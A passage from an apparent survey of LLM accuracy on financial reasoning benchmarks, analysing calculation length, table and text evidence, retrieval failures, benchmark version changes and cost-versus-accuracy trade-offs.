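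Unit errors can hide the effect of extra steps. In the main split, Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, scored 34.7% on lookups and 53.3% on bivariate calculations, even though lookups need fewer steps. It gave the right unit for only 42.5% of the numbers in that split. Missing units do the most harm to dollar amounts, which many lookups ask for, while ratios have no unit such as "millions" to omit. In the pilot, the model gave the right unit 95.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell as expected, from 66.0% on lookups to 31.8% on bivariate calculations.

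### Longer calculations and the choice of formula

Tang and colleagues graded the 2,238 questions in FinanceReasoning by the length of the program that solves them. Their difficulty score is

rc = ln(max(o, 1)) + ln(max(l + p, 1)),

where o is the number of operators, l the number of lines of code and p the number of pairs of parentheses. The logarithms mean that going from two operators to four adds as much difficulty as going from five to ten. The easy and medium sets have 1,000 questions each and the hard set 238.

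| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of operators | 1.77 | 3.79 | 10.12 |
| GPT-4o, in words, % | 86.8 | 84.6 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, with code, % | 88.1 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in words, % | 87.7 | 85.7 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with code, % | 88.4 | 88.2 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, in words, % | 89.8 | 91.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with code, % | 89.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 |

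Medium questions have twice as many operators as easy ones, but the models answered both with almost the same accuracy, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on the medium questions. Accuracy fell on the hard questions, though using code removed most of this drop for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The multiplication rule predicts scores that are far too low here. GPT-4o's easy score with code implies a success rate of about 93% per operation, which would give roughly 48% on questions with ten operations, but it scored 83.6%. When it reasoned in words instead of code, it scored 65.6%, compared with a prediction of about 45%. These predictions are rough because they treat every question in a set as having the average number of operators, but that can't explain gaps this wide. Most of the failures on easy questions must come from problems that don't grow in proportion to the length of the calculation,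 such as a misread question or a badly stated percentage.

DeepSeek-R1 appears to fail more often on hard questions almost entirely because it chooses the wrong formula more often. Tang and colleagues classified 80 of its errors, 20 on easy questions, 20 on medium ones and 40 on hard ones. Wrong formulas caused 5% of the easy failures, 30% of the medium ones and 35% of the hard ones. Combining those shares with the model's overall failure rates gives about half a formula error per 100 easy questions and five per 100 hard ones. Numerical calculation errors stayed at around five per 100 for both easy and hard questions. These estimates come from small samples.

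If so, supplying the formulas should help. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to a library of financial functions, its accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.6%.

The effect is larger on full company accounts. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, gave models complete financial statements from listed companies, averaging about 16,000 tokens. In some tasks, the models had to produce a table of several measures over several periods, averaging about eight values, and an answer counted only if every value was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 70.70% of these tables entirely right when the prompt included the formulas and 38.22% when it didn't.

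Several errors can share one cause, such as a wrong formula. A model that defines free cash flow wrongly will get it wrong in every period of the table, so one misunderstanding can produce four wrong values across four periods. Counting each step separately would treat these as four errors.

Tong and colleagues also found errors in steps that aren't stated in the question. Some reports give cumulative figures, so finding third-quarter revenue may require subtracting the six-month figure from the nine-month figure. The question looks like a lookup, but a model that copies the nine-month figure has skipped the subtraction. Other measures combine a balance on one date with a flow over a period. Inventory turnover, for example, compares a year's cost of sales with the stock held, so the model has to work out which balance or average to use.

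### When an early mistake carries forward

A wrong result can also make later results wrong, even when the later steps are done correctly. *FinMaster* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated company accounts and reports 58% accuracy on tasks that ask for one financial measure and 37% on tasks that ask for several. The paper attributes the drop to errors that spread through the calculation. But a task with several measures also gives a model more chances to make unrelated mistakes, and the comparison can't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

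*When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of earlier answers on later ones. It tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on French investment documents. The test includes 65 multiple-choice questions in conversations of five to ten turns. One conversation first asks for the maximum entry fee on €25,000 invested in one class of fund shares, then how the fee would differ for another class. Each model answered the questions twice, once with the correct answers to earlier questions in the conversation and once with its own.

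| Model | Correct earlier answers, % | Its own earlier answers, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.2 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 52.3 | 21.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.8 | 49.2 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 70.8 | 46.2 | 24.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.1 | 52.3 | 10.8 |

Every model did worse with its own earlier answers. The questions and documents were the same, so the earlier answers must account for the difference. Mouilleron and colleagues conclude that using a larger model does not protect against this. The scores support a weaker version of that claim. All six models scored between 46% and 59%, but on 65 questions that is a difference of only eight answers, too small to rank the models reliably.

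The test conditions probably enlarge the effect. The models had to answer briefly with no explanation, so they couldn't write out their working or notice mistakes in it. The documents were also fund prospectuses and similar disclosures, not company accounts. Still, the same mechanism applies when an analyst asks a chatbot for a company's debt, then its debt ratio, then the change in that ratio. If the first answer is wrong, the next two will be wrong even if the model makes no further mistakes. Correcting the first figure before continuing would prevent the later errors.

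### Results from newer models

A search found no results by number of steps for the most capable models of 2026 on company filings. The nearest evidence is from *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026), which uses 24 synthetic spreadsheets modeled on the records of private equity funds, which buy and sell whole companies. The questions range from single lookups to a median of ratios across all funds, and are grouped into levels by how many operations and columns they involve. Over all levels combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.4% correctly, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning 80.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning 80.2%.

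The size of the spreadsheet had a large effect. The ten model configurations averaged 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which lists 152 companies in eight funds. Part of the gap may come from weak older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose input limit was too small for six of the files. But Ravnik and colleagues report the same pattern of difficulty across all ten configurations.

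FinQA counts adding up a whole row as one step, so its step count would miss much of the difficulty of adding up a long column of figures. A model that reads a spreadsheet as text has to find every relevant cell, leave out those that belong to another fund, and keep an accurate running total. For a sum like this, the number of values the model must read correctly may predict the risk of error better than the number of operations.

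## Are tables, text or a mix of the two hardest?

In FinQA's 2021 results, table-only questions were the easiest and mixed questions the hardest. That order may not hold for real filings, because FinQA's tables are short and simple. Later tests show that long tables, multiple tables and faulty cells can all cause many errors, even without any text.

### FinQA's results by evidence source

Chen and colleagues divided their best system's results by the evidence each question needed.

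| FinQA questions | Right final number, % | Right calculation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Table-only | 67.38 | 64.48 |
| Text-only | 54.86 | 53.70 |
| Mixed | 43.80 | 41.61 |

If the 1,147 test questions had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 160 were mixed and 270 were text-only. With groups that small, the 11-point gap between mixed and text-only questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true gap could be tiny. The 24-point gap between table-only and mixed questions is too large to be due to chance.

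Chen and colleagues suggest that tables may be easier to learn because their structure is more uniform. The system's design may also have favored tables. It rewrote each table row as a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", so the model received every number with its name and year. Garmin's prose lists three years and then three amounts, which a reader has to match in order.

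The number of training questions of each type may have mattered too. If the training questions had the same mix as the full dataset, the system was trained on about 3,900 table-only questions, 1,500 text-only ones and 900 mixed ones. Its accuracy was also highest on table-only questions and lowest on mixed ones. Current general-purpose models don't depend on FinQA's training questions in this way, so their ranking may be different.

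The search also had more chances to fail on mixed questions, which need at least one table row and one sentence. By comparison, 46.30% of all FinQA questions need only a single row or sentence. The search found 89.66% of the necessary evidence, and it fails on a question that needs two pieces if it misses either one. Supplying the correct evidence raised the system's accuracy from 61.24% to 70.00%, but those figures cover all questions, not mixed questions alone.

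### What a mixed question adds

To answer a mixed question, a model has to match names, periods and units between a table and prose. In a table, a column heading gives the year for every figure below it, and a caption often gives the unit for the whole table. In prose, each number needs its own year and unit, and the writer may leave them out. The Microsoft question about cloud revenue combines figures in billions from the text with figures in millions from the table. In the Garmin question, the names differ because the text gives the value of shares that vested, while the table gives the value of options granted.

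One name can also refer to two amounts. Srivastava and colleagues include a question about a company's portfolio of distressed loans, where the table gives a carrying amount of $469 million at the end of 2010. The reference answer is the $77 million allowance for losses as a share of that amount, 77 / 469 = 16.42%. The model used a carrying amount of $392 million, which excludes the allowance and does not appear in the table. It divided 469 by 392 and answered 119.64%.

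In the Mohawk Commons case from FAITH, models had to restore the price of a fund's 90% interest in a shopping center venture. The solution Zhang and colleagues describe uses two figures from the sentence and two from a table, which shows how much an answer can depend on combining text and a table.

| Figure | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the shopping center | Sentence | $62.1 million |
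| Fund's interest in the venture | Sentence | 90% |
| Reporting company's share of the mortgage | Table | $7.2 million |
| Reporting company's ownership | Table | 18.1% |

The calculation has three steps, in millions of dollars:

1. Total mortgage: 7.2 / 0.181 ≈ 39.7
2. Amount the owners had to pay: 62.1 − 39.7 = 22.4
3. The fund's 90%: 22.4 × 0.90 ≈ 20.2

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9 million without using the table. The sentence gives a price and a percentage but doesn't mention a mortgage, so a reader could easily think nothing else is needed.

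Using the table can cause other errors. The two percentages describe different owners, and a model that divided the company's debt by the fund's 90% would answer $48.7 million. The method also assumes that the mortgage had not changed much after the fund bought its interest in January 2023, because the table comes from an annual report filed in 2024.

The answer also depends on rounding. Dividing 7.2 by 0.181 gives 39.8 to one decimal place, not 39.7, and using the unrounded result gives a final answer of $20.1 million. FAITH's grading rule rounds the model's answer and the reference answer to the precision of the coarser one. Under that rule, $20 million is correct but $20.1 million is not. The rounded inputs are consistent with any answer from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million, so they can't determine the first decimal place.

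### Is the mix hard, or the number of steps?

The Mohawk Commons calculation needs three steps and two kinds of evidence, and either could explain why models fail. We can't separate these explanations using FinQA's published scores either, because Chen and colleagues reported accuracy by evidence source and by number of steps independently.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of steps does not fully explain the system's 43.80% score on mixed questions. The system scored 59.08% on two-step questions and 22.78% on longer ones. If mixing sources made no difference and every mixed question took at least two steps, about 42% of the mixed questions would need three or more steps to produce that score. Mixed questions would then make up around 68 of the roughly 79 questions of that length in the test, which seems unlikely when only a seventh of the dataset is mixed. If some mixed questions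 took one step, the share needing three or more would have to be even higher.

Unit conversion could explain part of the difference. The system did badly on questions that need a constant, and combining a figure in billions from the text with one in millions from a table requires a constant.

Sorting the questions by both evidence type and number of steps would help separate these explanations. The table below shows roughly how many of FinQA's 1,147 test questions would fall in each group if the two were unrelated.

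| | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-only | 423 | 234 | 59 |
| Text-only | 159 | 88 | 22 |
| Mixed | 96 | 53 | 13 |

If only the number of steps mattered, accuracy would be about the same down each column. If mixing sources were hard in itself, mixed questions would score lower in every column. Splitting the questions again by whether they need a unit conversion would show how much of the remaining gap comes from units.

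Thirteen questions are too few for a reliable percentage. For models that weren't trained on FinQA, researchers could use all 8,281 questions, which would raise the smallest group to about 96. *MultiHiertt* would suit the comparison better, since it has much larger shares of mixed questions and long calculations.

Much of the data for newer models already exists. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on 1,138 FinQA questions to study whether a model's confidence predicts its errors. They released the answers, each marked right or wrong. Anyone could match those marks to FinQA's evidence labels and written calculations to fill in the table.

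*TabularMath* (2025) uses software to turn math problems written as text into tables, changing the form of the evidence but not the calculation. Nearly all the models did worse with the tables, and their accuracy fell further as the tables became more complex. In FinQA, by contrast, table-only questions were easier than text-only ones. The *TabularMath* problems are not about company accounts, but they allow a fairer comparison because FinQA's table and text questions ask for different things.

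### Larger and more complicated tables

FinQA's tables were unusually tidy. Chen and colleagues left out pages with several tables and any long or heavily nested table, and they merged double headers into one. The remaining tables average 6.36 rows. The researchers present the restriction to regular layouts as a first step, so the 67.38% score shouldn't be applied to a full balance sheet or a note with several tables.

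FinQA also gives the model the right page, so tables may lose some of their advantage when a system has to search for its evidence. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues note in *T2-RAGBench* that common search methods work well on prose but struggle with tables, partly because numbers carry little meaning on their own.

Srivastava and colleagues compared five ways of prompting GPT-4 on FinQA and on MultiHiertt, where most tables have layered headings. The table here leaves out the least accurate method, which reduced each source table to a smaller one and often lost information.

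| Prompting method | FinQA, % | MultiHiertt, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 65.12 | 41.35 | 23.8 |
| Working in words | 72.38 | 55.13 | 17.3 |
| Code | 75.26 | 67.23 | 8.0 |
| Recall, extract, break down, answer | 76.05 | 70.32 | 5.7 |

With the last method, the model recalls relevant financial knowledge, lists the figures it will use, breaks the calculation into single operations and then answers. This shrinks the gap from 24 points to 6, so much of the gap came from how the model worked through the question. PaLM 2, a weaker model, still has a 24-point gap with the same method.

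GPT-4's remaining gap seems to come from difficulty finding the right figures. Missing or wrong evidence accounted for 52% of the classified errors in MultiHiertt, compared with 35% in FinQA. Srivastava and colleagues don't state which model and prompt produced those errors, but the printed examples follow the format of the last method. If GPT-4 produced the errors using that method, evidence errors affected about 15 of every 100 MultiHiertt questions and 8 of every 100 FinQA questions. All other errors combined would then be about equally common in the two datasets, at 14 and 15 per 100. Longer calculations may also contribute to the difference, because they need more figures.

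In one of the paper's examples, the question is what share of an insurance group's mortgages and other loans belonged to its asset management division. The reference answer is 4,884 / 28,418 = 17.2%. Instead of 4,884, the model used 68,280, the total at the bottom of the same column, and got 240%, which is impossible for a part of a whole. The layout apparently confused people too. In the paper's copy of the table, 4,884 is under financial services and the figure for asset management is 76, so the headings must be off by one column in either the copy or the reference answer.

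Srivastava and colleagues also labeled MultiHiertt questions by the number of table rows, the depth of the headings and the share of empty cells. They report the number of questions in each group but not the accuracy, so their results don't show which feature lowers accuracy the most.

### Newer models and table layout

*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared layouts directly. It used 3,000 questions from 14 datasets, including FinQA, and presented the tables to the models as images. The results below are for GPT-5.4 and the best open-weight model, with extended reasoning turned off.

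| Layout | Questions | GPT-5.4, % | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table | 300 | 73.0 | 52.3 |
| Table with text | 300 | 86.7 | 58.3 |
| Layered headings or merged cells | 1,000 | 81.7 | 59.7 |
| Long table | 700 | 68.9 | 52.1 |
| Two to five tables | 700 | 61.3 | 53.1 |

GPT-5.4 did best on tables accompanied by text and worst on groups of tables. This doesn't prove that adding text makes a question easier, because Yang and colleagues didn't match difficulty across layouts. They favored the most demanding questions within each layout and replaced trivial ones, so the questions about simple tables may be harder than the rest. Difficulty had a much larger effect than layout, with GPT-5.4 scoring 93.6% on easy questions and 47.0% on hard ones.

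Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in another comparison by using the same questions throughout. They blanked out some cells in each table and checked that the remaining cells were enough to answer the question. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 84.8%. Irrelevant figures seem to distract the model, although the choice of visible cells may also have given it a hint. FinQA's six-row tables contain relatively few such distractions. When they instead split the tables into separate blocks, accuracy fell to 68.8%.

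Turning on extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's average accuracy across all layouts from 72.1% to 95.6%. An average this high leaves much less room for differences between layouts, so an analyst who uses a model with reasoning on should expect smaller gaps than those in the table.

### Faulty cells

Even a simple table causes errors if its contents are wrong. Auditing should make such faults uncommon in published accounts, but software can introduce them when it converts a filing to text.

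*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on general tables, such as records of taxi trips and films. The tables contained planted faults: missing values, wrong values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between cells. Three models answered 154 questions using the faulty table, a copy with the relevant faults marked, and a copy that people had repaired. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent when they could run code.

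| Model | Faulty table | Faults marked | Table repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

The models were nearly always right when the tables were repaired, so they could do the calculations. Marking the faults added only 8 to 11 points, and those gains could be due to chance. When a faulty cell is marked, the model still has to work out the correct value or leave the row out.

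The reviewers replaced a faulty value when the table showed what it should be and removed the row when it didn't. Removing a row is rarely acceptable in company accounts, because a missing cost changes the profit. But accounts often contain enough information to restore a lost figure. If conversion deleted Larkfield's 2024 restructuring charge, a reader could recover it from the other lines: 4,800 − 3,000 − 1,224 − 480 = 96.

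In a separate test without code, all three models also noticed faults more often near the bottom of the table than near the top. GPT-5 Mini found every relevant faulty row 60.6% of the time when those rows were near the bottom and 43.9% of the time when they were near the top.

The researchers therefore had models inspect five copies of each table with the rows in different orders, then gave them instructions for handling the suspected faults. Across five models, this raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points over using code alone, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Qwen Plus's inspections found every relevant faulty row for 111 questions, but it still answered 39 of them wrong. Shuffling rows would also be risky in a financial statement, where a row labelled "other" or "total" may be unclear without the lines above it.

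## What changes when the system must find the evidence itself?

Language models answer far fewer questions correctly when they have to find the evidence themselves, mainly because the search misses passages they need. Agents can search again when the first search fails, and the best ones now score just under 70% on a demanding test of analysts' work.

### From one page to many filings

FinQA gives the model a short page that contains the answer. An analyst usually starts with only a question, a company and a year, so the system has to choose the filing and find the right page in it. Larkfield's latest 10-K covers three years, which is enough for the margin question. A six-year trend takes two annual reports, and a comparison with four competitors takes five. If a search finds each passage 90% of the time and its misses are unrelated, it will find all five passages for that comparison 59%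 of the time.

An early test, FinanceBench (2023), removed part of this help. The Decoder's *Language models are a poor choice for answering financial questions, study says* reports that Patronus AI, a company that evaluates language models, wrote more than 10,000 questions about large companies' filings. One asks for Coca-Cola's cost of goods sold as a share of its 2021 revenue. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the four models tested, answering 79% correctly when the prompt contained almost the entire report. It didn't have to search, so this score measures how well it read a long document. The models often refused to answer or invented figures. Models of that time were also known to miss information in the middle of long texts.

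In newer tests, models often don't get the document. Snorkel AI, a data company, gives agents a database and a tool for running code, and asks them questions based on 10-K filings. GPT-5 and o3 score highest, at 81%. That is close to GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2023, but these agents had to find the figures first, and the questions are different.

Long documents still cause errors too. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led *CorpFin*, a test of long credit agreements, with 73.19%. Vals AI, the company behind the test, has retired it as saturated, although the top model still missed more than a quarter of the marks.

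### Several companies or several years

*Fin-RATE* measures reading and searching separately. Its 7,500 questions are divided equally among three tasks and cover filings that 43 companies published from 2020 to 2025. The first task needs a single passage, which averages about 2,600 words. The second compares companies and needs 5.6 passages on average. The third follows one company over several years and needs three. Some questions ask for explanations instead of numbers. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers when the models received the right passages.

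| | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Fin-R1, a finance model | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Averaging the paper's published scores shows that accuracy fell by 18.60 percentage points when tasks moved from one document to several companies, and by 14.35 points when they moved to several years. The models lost about 65% of their accuracy on company comparisons and 50% on questions about several years. The paper's abstract reports the point drops as percentages and swaps the two tasks.

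GPT-5's share of fully correct answers stayed the same, but more of its answers were wrong and fewer were just incomplete. Factual errors or contradictions appeared in 15% of its answers about one passage, 24% of those about several years and 29% of those about several companies.

For some weaker models, much of the drop came from empty or off-topic answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to one of the 2,500 single-passage questions and 1,517 of the 2,500 company comparisons. The comparisons included an average of roughly 15,000 words of evidence, which may have been more than the model could handle.

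When models did answer a comparison, they often confused the companies or claimed differences that the evidence didn't support. One model credited Cadiz, a California water company, with another company's improved cash position, and mixed 2021 data into an analysis of 2020. On questions about several years, the most common error was misunderstanding the question, which accounted for 35% of errors. Models tended to summarize each year separately when asked for a trend. One model found the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year.

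### What a failed search does to accuracy

The tests behind those scores did not involve searching for the passages. In a second experiment, the researchers took 500 questions from each task and gave the models the top five passages from a search. The table shows each model's best result across five search methods, in percent.

| Task | GPT-5, right passages | GPT-5, search | Qwen3-235B, right passages | Qwen3-235B, search |
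|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage | 43.0 | 26.2 | 39.9 | 23.8 |
| Several companies | 43.6 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Several years | 43.5 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 5.6 |

GPT-5 scored about 17 points lower on single-passage questions and 33 points lower on company comparisons when it had to search for the evidence. The true losses on the last two tasks may be larger, because the search experiment left out questions that needed more than five passages.

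For questions comparing companies, the best search method found only 9.73% of the needed evidence in its first ten results. For questions about several years, a different method did best, finding about 44%. In 57.6% of the company comparisons, the search found nothing from at least one of the companies.

The best search method also depended on the question. Keyword search, which matches exact words, found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a method that matches by meaning. But matching by meaning was more than twice as likely to find passages from several companies (23.8% versus 10.4%), perhaps because companies describe the same thing in different words.

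A passage cut from a filing can also lose the details that identify it. A few rows of Larkfield's income statement might not include the company's name or the units. Contextual retrieval adds a short description to each passage before indexing it, such as "Larkfield Tools, 10-K for the year ended June 30, 2025, in millions." *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) uses this method for SpaceX's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Splitting such a long document into plain blocks of equal size had become unreliable, although the paper notes that annual and quarterly reports rarely cause this problem.

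Even with better search, other errors remain. *FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system that breaks up a question according to what its database contains. Misunderstood questions caused 15% and 6% of its errors on two tests, compared with up to 31% of the errors in the systems it was compared against. The paper concludes that getting the numbers right is now the main obstacle. The percentages are shares of each system's errors, so they don't show how many mistakes the better search prevented.

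A system also needs to detect when its search has failed. Nandula tests this with 125 questions where the supplied pages don't contain the requested figure, so the only correct response is "not found".

### How the Finance Agent benchmark works

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tested agents that do their own research. Finance professionals wrote 537 questions of nine types and gave each question a reference answer and the steps to reach it.

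| Task type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Salesforce's revenue in one quarter |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Microsoft's products and business model |
| Numerical reasoning | 83 | Growth of Amazon's cloud business |
| Complex retrieval | 29 | A drug developer's latest capital raise |
| Adjustments | 43 | An insurer's adjusted profit |
| Beat or miss | 69 | A chip equipment maker's revenue against its own forecasts |
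| Trends | 33 | Airbnb's fastest-growing region |
| Financial modeling | 47 | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions |
| Market analysis | 34 | Revenue growth of five technology companies |

The agents had four tools. Two searched the web and EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. A third downloaded a page and stored its text, and the fourth passed stored text to the model.

In one question, the agent must work out how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed from the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024. It has to find two annual reports, locate the table of share purchases in each, and add up three months. The total fell 78.7%, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. The arithmetic is easy, but an agent that opens the wrong year's report can't get the right answer.

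A language model graded the answers against a list of facts and checked them for contradictions with a reference answer. For a question about how gross profit per car changed from 2019 to 2024 at Carvana, an online car dealer, the list has five items: the two figures, the growth rate and two reasons for the growth. The grading is strict. In an invented example from *Mint-Agent* (2026), an answer that gives the right revenue and growth but an operating margin of 14.0% instead of 14.3% scores zero, even though it meets two of the three criteria.

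When every task type has equal weight, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 46.8%, and no model passed 50%, as Bigeard and colleagues state. By a simple count of questions, o3 got 51.4% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning got 52.0%. These scores are higher because the test has more of the easier retrieval questions.

The better models usually searched more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 12 turns per question, while Llama 4 Maverick took 3.5 and sometimes tried to extract information from documents that didn't exist. But searching more wasn't enough by itself. GPT-4o Mini made nearly 25 tool calls per question but often repeated ones that had failed.

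### Why scores from different versions don't compare

The benchmark has changed several times. The table draws on Bigeard and colleagues' paper and Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* and *Finance Agent v2*.

| | Original (2025) | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the dataset | 537 | 537, after an expert review | 927 |
| Questions behind the scores | 537 | 337 | 450 |
| Tools | Four | Four, with a new web search service | Six, adding a calculator and share prices |
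| Credit for an answer | All or nothing | All or nothing | Partial, or zero if an essential fact is wrong |
| Highest score | o3, 46.8% | Claude Opus 4.7, 64.37% | Gemini 4 Argon, 65.40% |

Version 1.1 also replaced phrases such as "current year" with exact dates and added an instruction for agents not to round intermediate results. Some of the rise from 46.8% to 64.37% may therefore come from clearer questions and instructions.

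Even changing the search service can alter the results an agent gets. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) took EDGAR searches that one agent had made through a paid service and repeated them on the SEC's own. Of the 40 searches that returned something on both, only 27 had the same first result. The SEC's service still returned all 81 main filings that the paid one had found for the companies named in the searches, so an agent that looked past the first result could still reach them.

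Version 2, which Vals AI's *News* page dates to May 12, 2026, was harder. Scores fell from 64.37% to 51.51% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 63.33% to 51.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 65.40% on version 2. Its 14-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 reflects real progress, because both models were tested on the same version.

The move to version 2.1 raised scores again. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, dated November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 69.47% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 60.75%. Of the top 38 models, 24 also have a score on version 2, and 23 of those score higher on version 2.1. The average gain across the 24 is 6.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 58.59% to 67.85%. Version 2.1 must therefore have easier questions, more lenient grading or better tools, so not all of the 23-point rise from 46.8% to 69.47%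 is progress by the models.

### Results by task type

Vals AI published the best score in each of version 2's nine categories, which replaced several of the original ones.

| Task type | Best score, % | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings against forecasts | 84.8 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| General qualitative | 83.4 | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
| General quantitative | 81.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Share price reactions and returns | 79.7 | Gemini 4 Argon |
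| Changes in disclosure | 74.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Adjustments to reported profit | 60.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Valuations of similar companies | 52.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Prices paid in past acquisitions | 49.8 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Financial modeling | 34.5 | Muse Spark 1.2 |

No single model achieved all of these scores, so a user should expect somewhat lower scores from any one model. Scores were lowest in categories that require figures from several companies or a long chain of calculations. Valuing similar companies, for example, can mean finding debts in each company's footnotes and adjusting for them.

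Even a general quantitative question can depend on one choice of figure. One asks whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in fiscal 2025 or 2020. Insurers owe rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, with a minimum of 80% or 85% depending on the type of plan. For the company as a whole, the calculation is:

- 2025: 157,702 / 171,556 = 91.92%
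- 2020: 86,264 / 100,055 = 86.22%

Both are above the 85% minimum. But Centene also reports combined premium and service revenue, which was $103,800 million in 2020. Dividing by that total gives 83.11%, which is below the minimum and suggests that Centene may have owed rebates. The model in Vals AI's example used the right denominator and passed every check.

These scores give partial credit to answers that get the essential facts right but miss smaller ones, so they overstate how many answers are fully correct. When Vals AI counted only answers that passed every check, it reported two different scores for the best model, 50.88% and 55.79%.

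### Close scores and very different costs

The top ten models on version 2.1 score within four points of each other. If version 2.1 scores are based on 450 questions, as version 2 scores were, a score near 68% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a different set of questions could change the order of the leaders. The nine-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is less likely to be due to chance.

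Costs vary much more than scores do.

| Model | Score, % | Cost per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47 | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85 | $8.91 | 33 min |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54 | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| Muse Ember | 63.83 | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75 | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

On 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $4,650 more than Inkling 2 Small and score the equivalent of about 19 more correct answers. Bigeard and colleagues put the cost of an expert answering one question at $25.66, so the same $4,650 would buy about 180 expert answers. If Inkling gets about a third of its answers wrong, having experts redo 180 of them at random would correct nearly 60 wrong answers.

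This estimate assumes that the experts make no mistakes and that partial credit can be treated as a share of correct answers. It also uses the cost of expert work on the 2025 questions, which were easier. But even if the new questions took experts three times as long, their work would correct about as many answers as the more expensive model would. The cheaper model therefore looks like the better choice for someone who will have people check the answers anyway.

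The ranking also depends on the test. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. GPT-6 Astra came first, meeting 57.6% of the grading criteria, though the differences among the top four systems were not statistically significant. It ranks 31st on Finance Agent 2.1. This may be partly because Sonwalkar ran each model in its own agent software, while Vals AI gave every model the same tools in version 2 of Finance Agent.

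Sonwalkar also found that models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence relevant to a decision but didn't act on it. Cheng and colleagues designed FinanceComplexQA to detect the second problem. Their question writers can label each piece of evidence as necessary, optional or misleading. These labels distinguish systems that only find the right page from those that also use it.

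### Single figures and fiscal years

Chatbots have done poorly at finding a single reported number when a company's fiscal year doesn't match the calendar year, even though this should be the easiest kind of search. In Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, chatbots from 2025 answered 500 questions, each about one figure in a company's official documents. For 170 of the questions, the company's fiscal year differed from the calendar year. Subtracting the results for those 170 from the totals gives approximate scores for the other 330.

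| Exact answers, % | All 500 | Fiscal year differs (170) | Other companies (330) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa's database | 91.6 | 88.2 | 93 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 64.2 | 42.4 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | 57.2 | 40.6 | 66 |
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2 | 22.4 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4 | 17.6 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8 | 8.2 | 14 |

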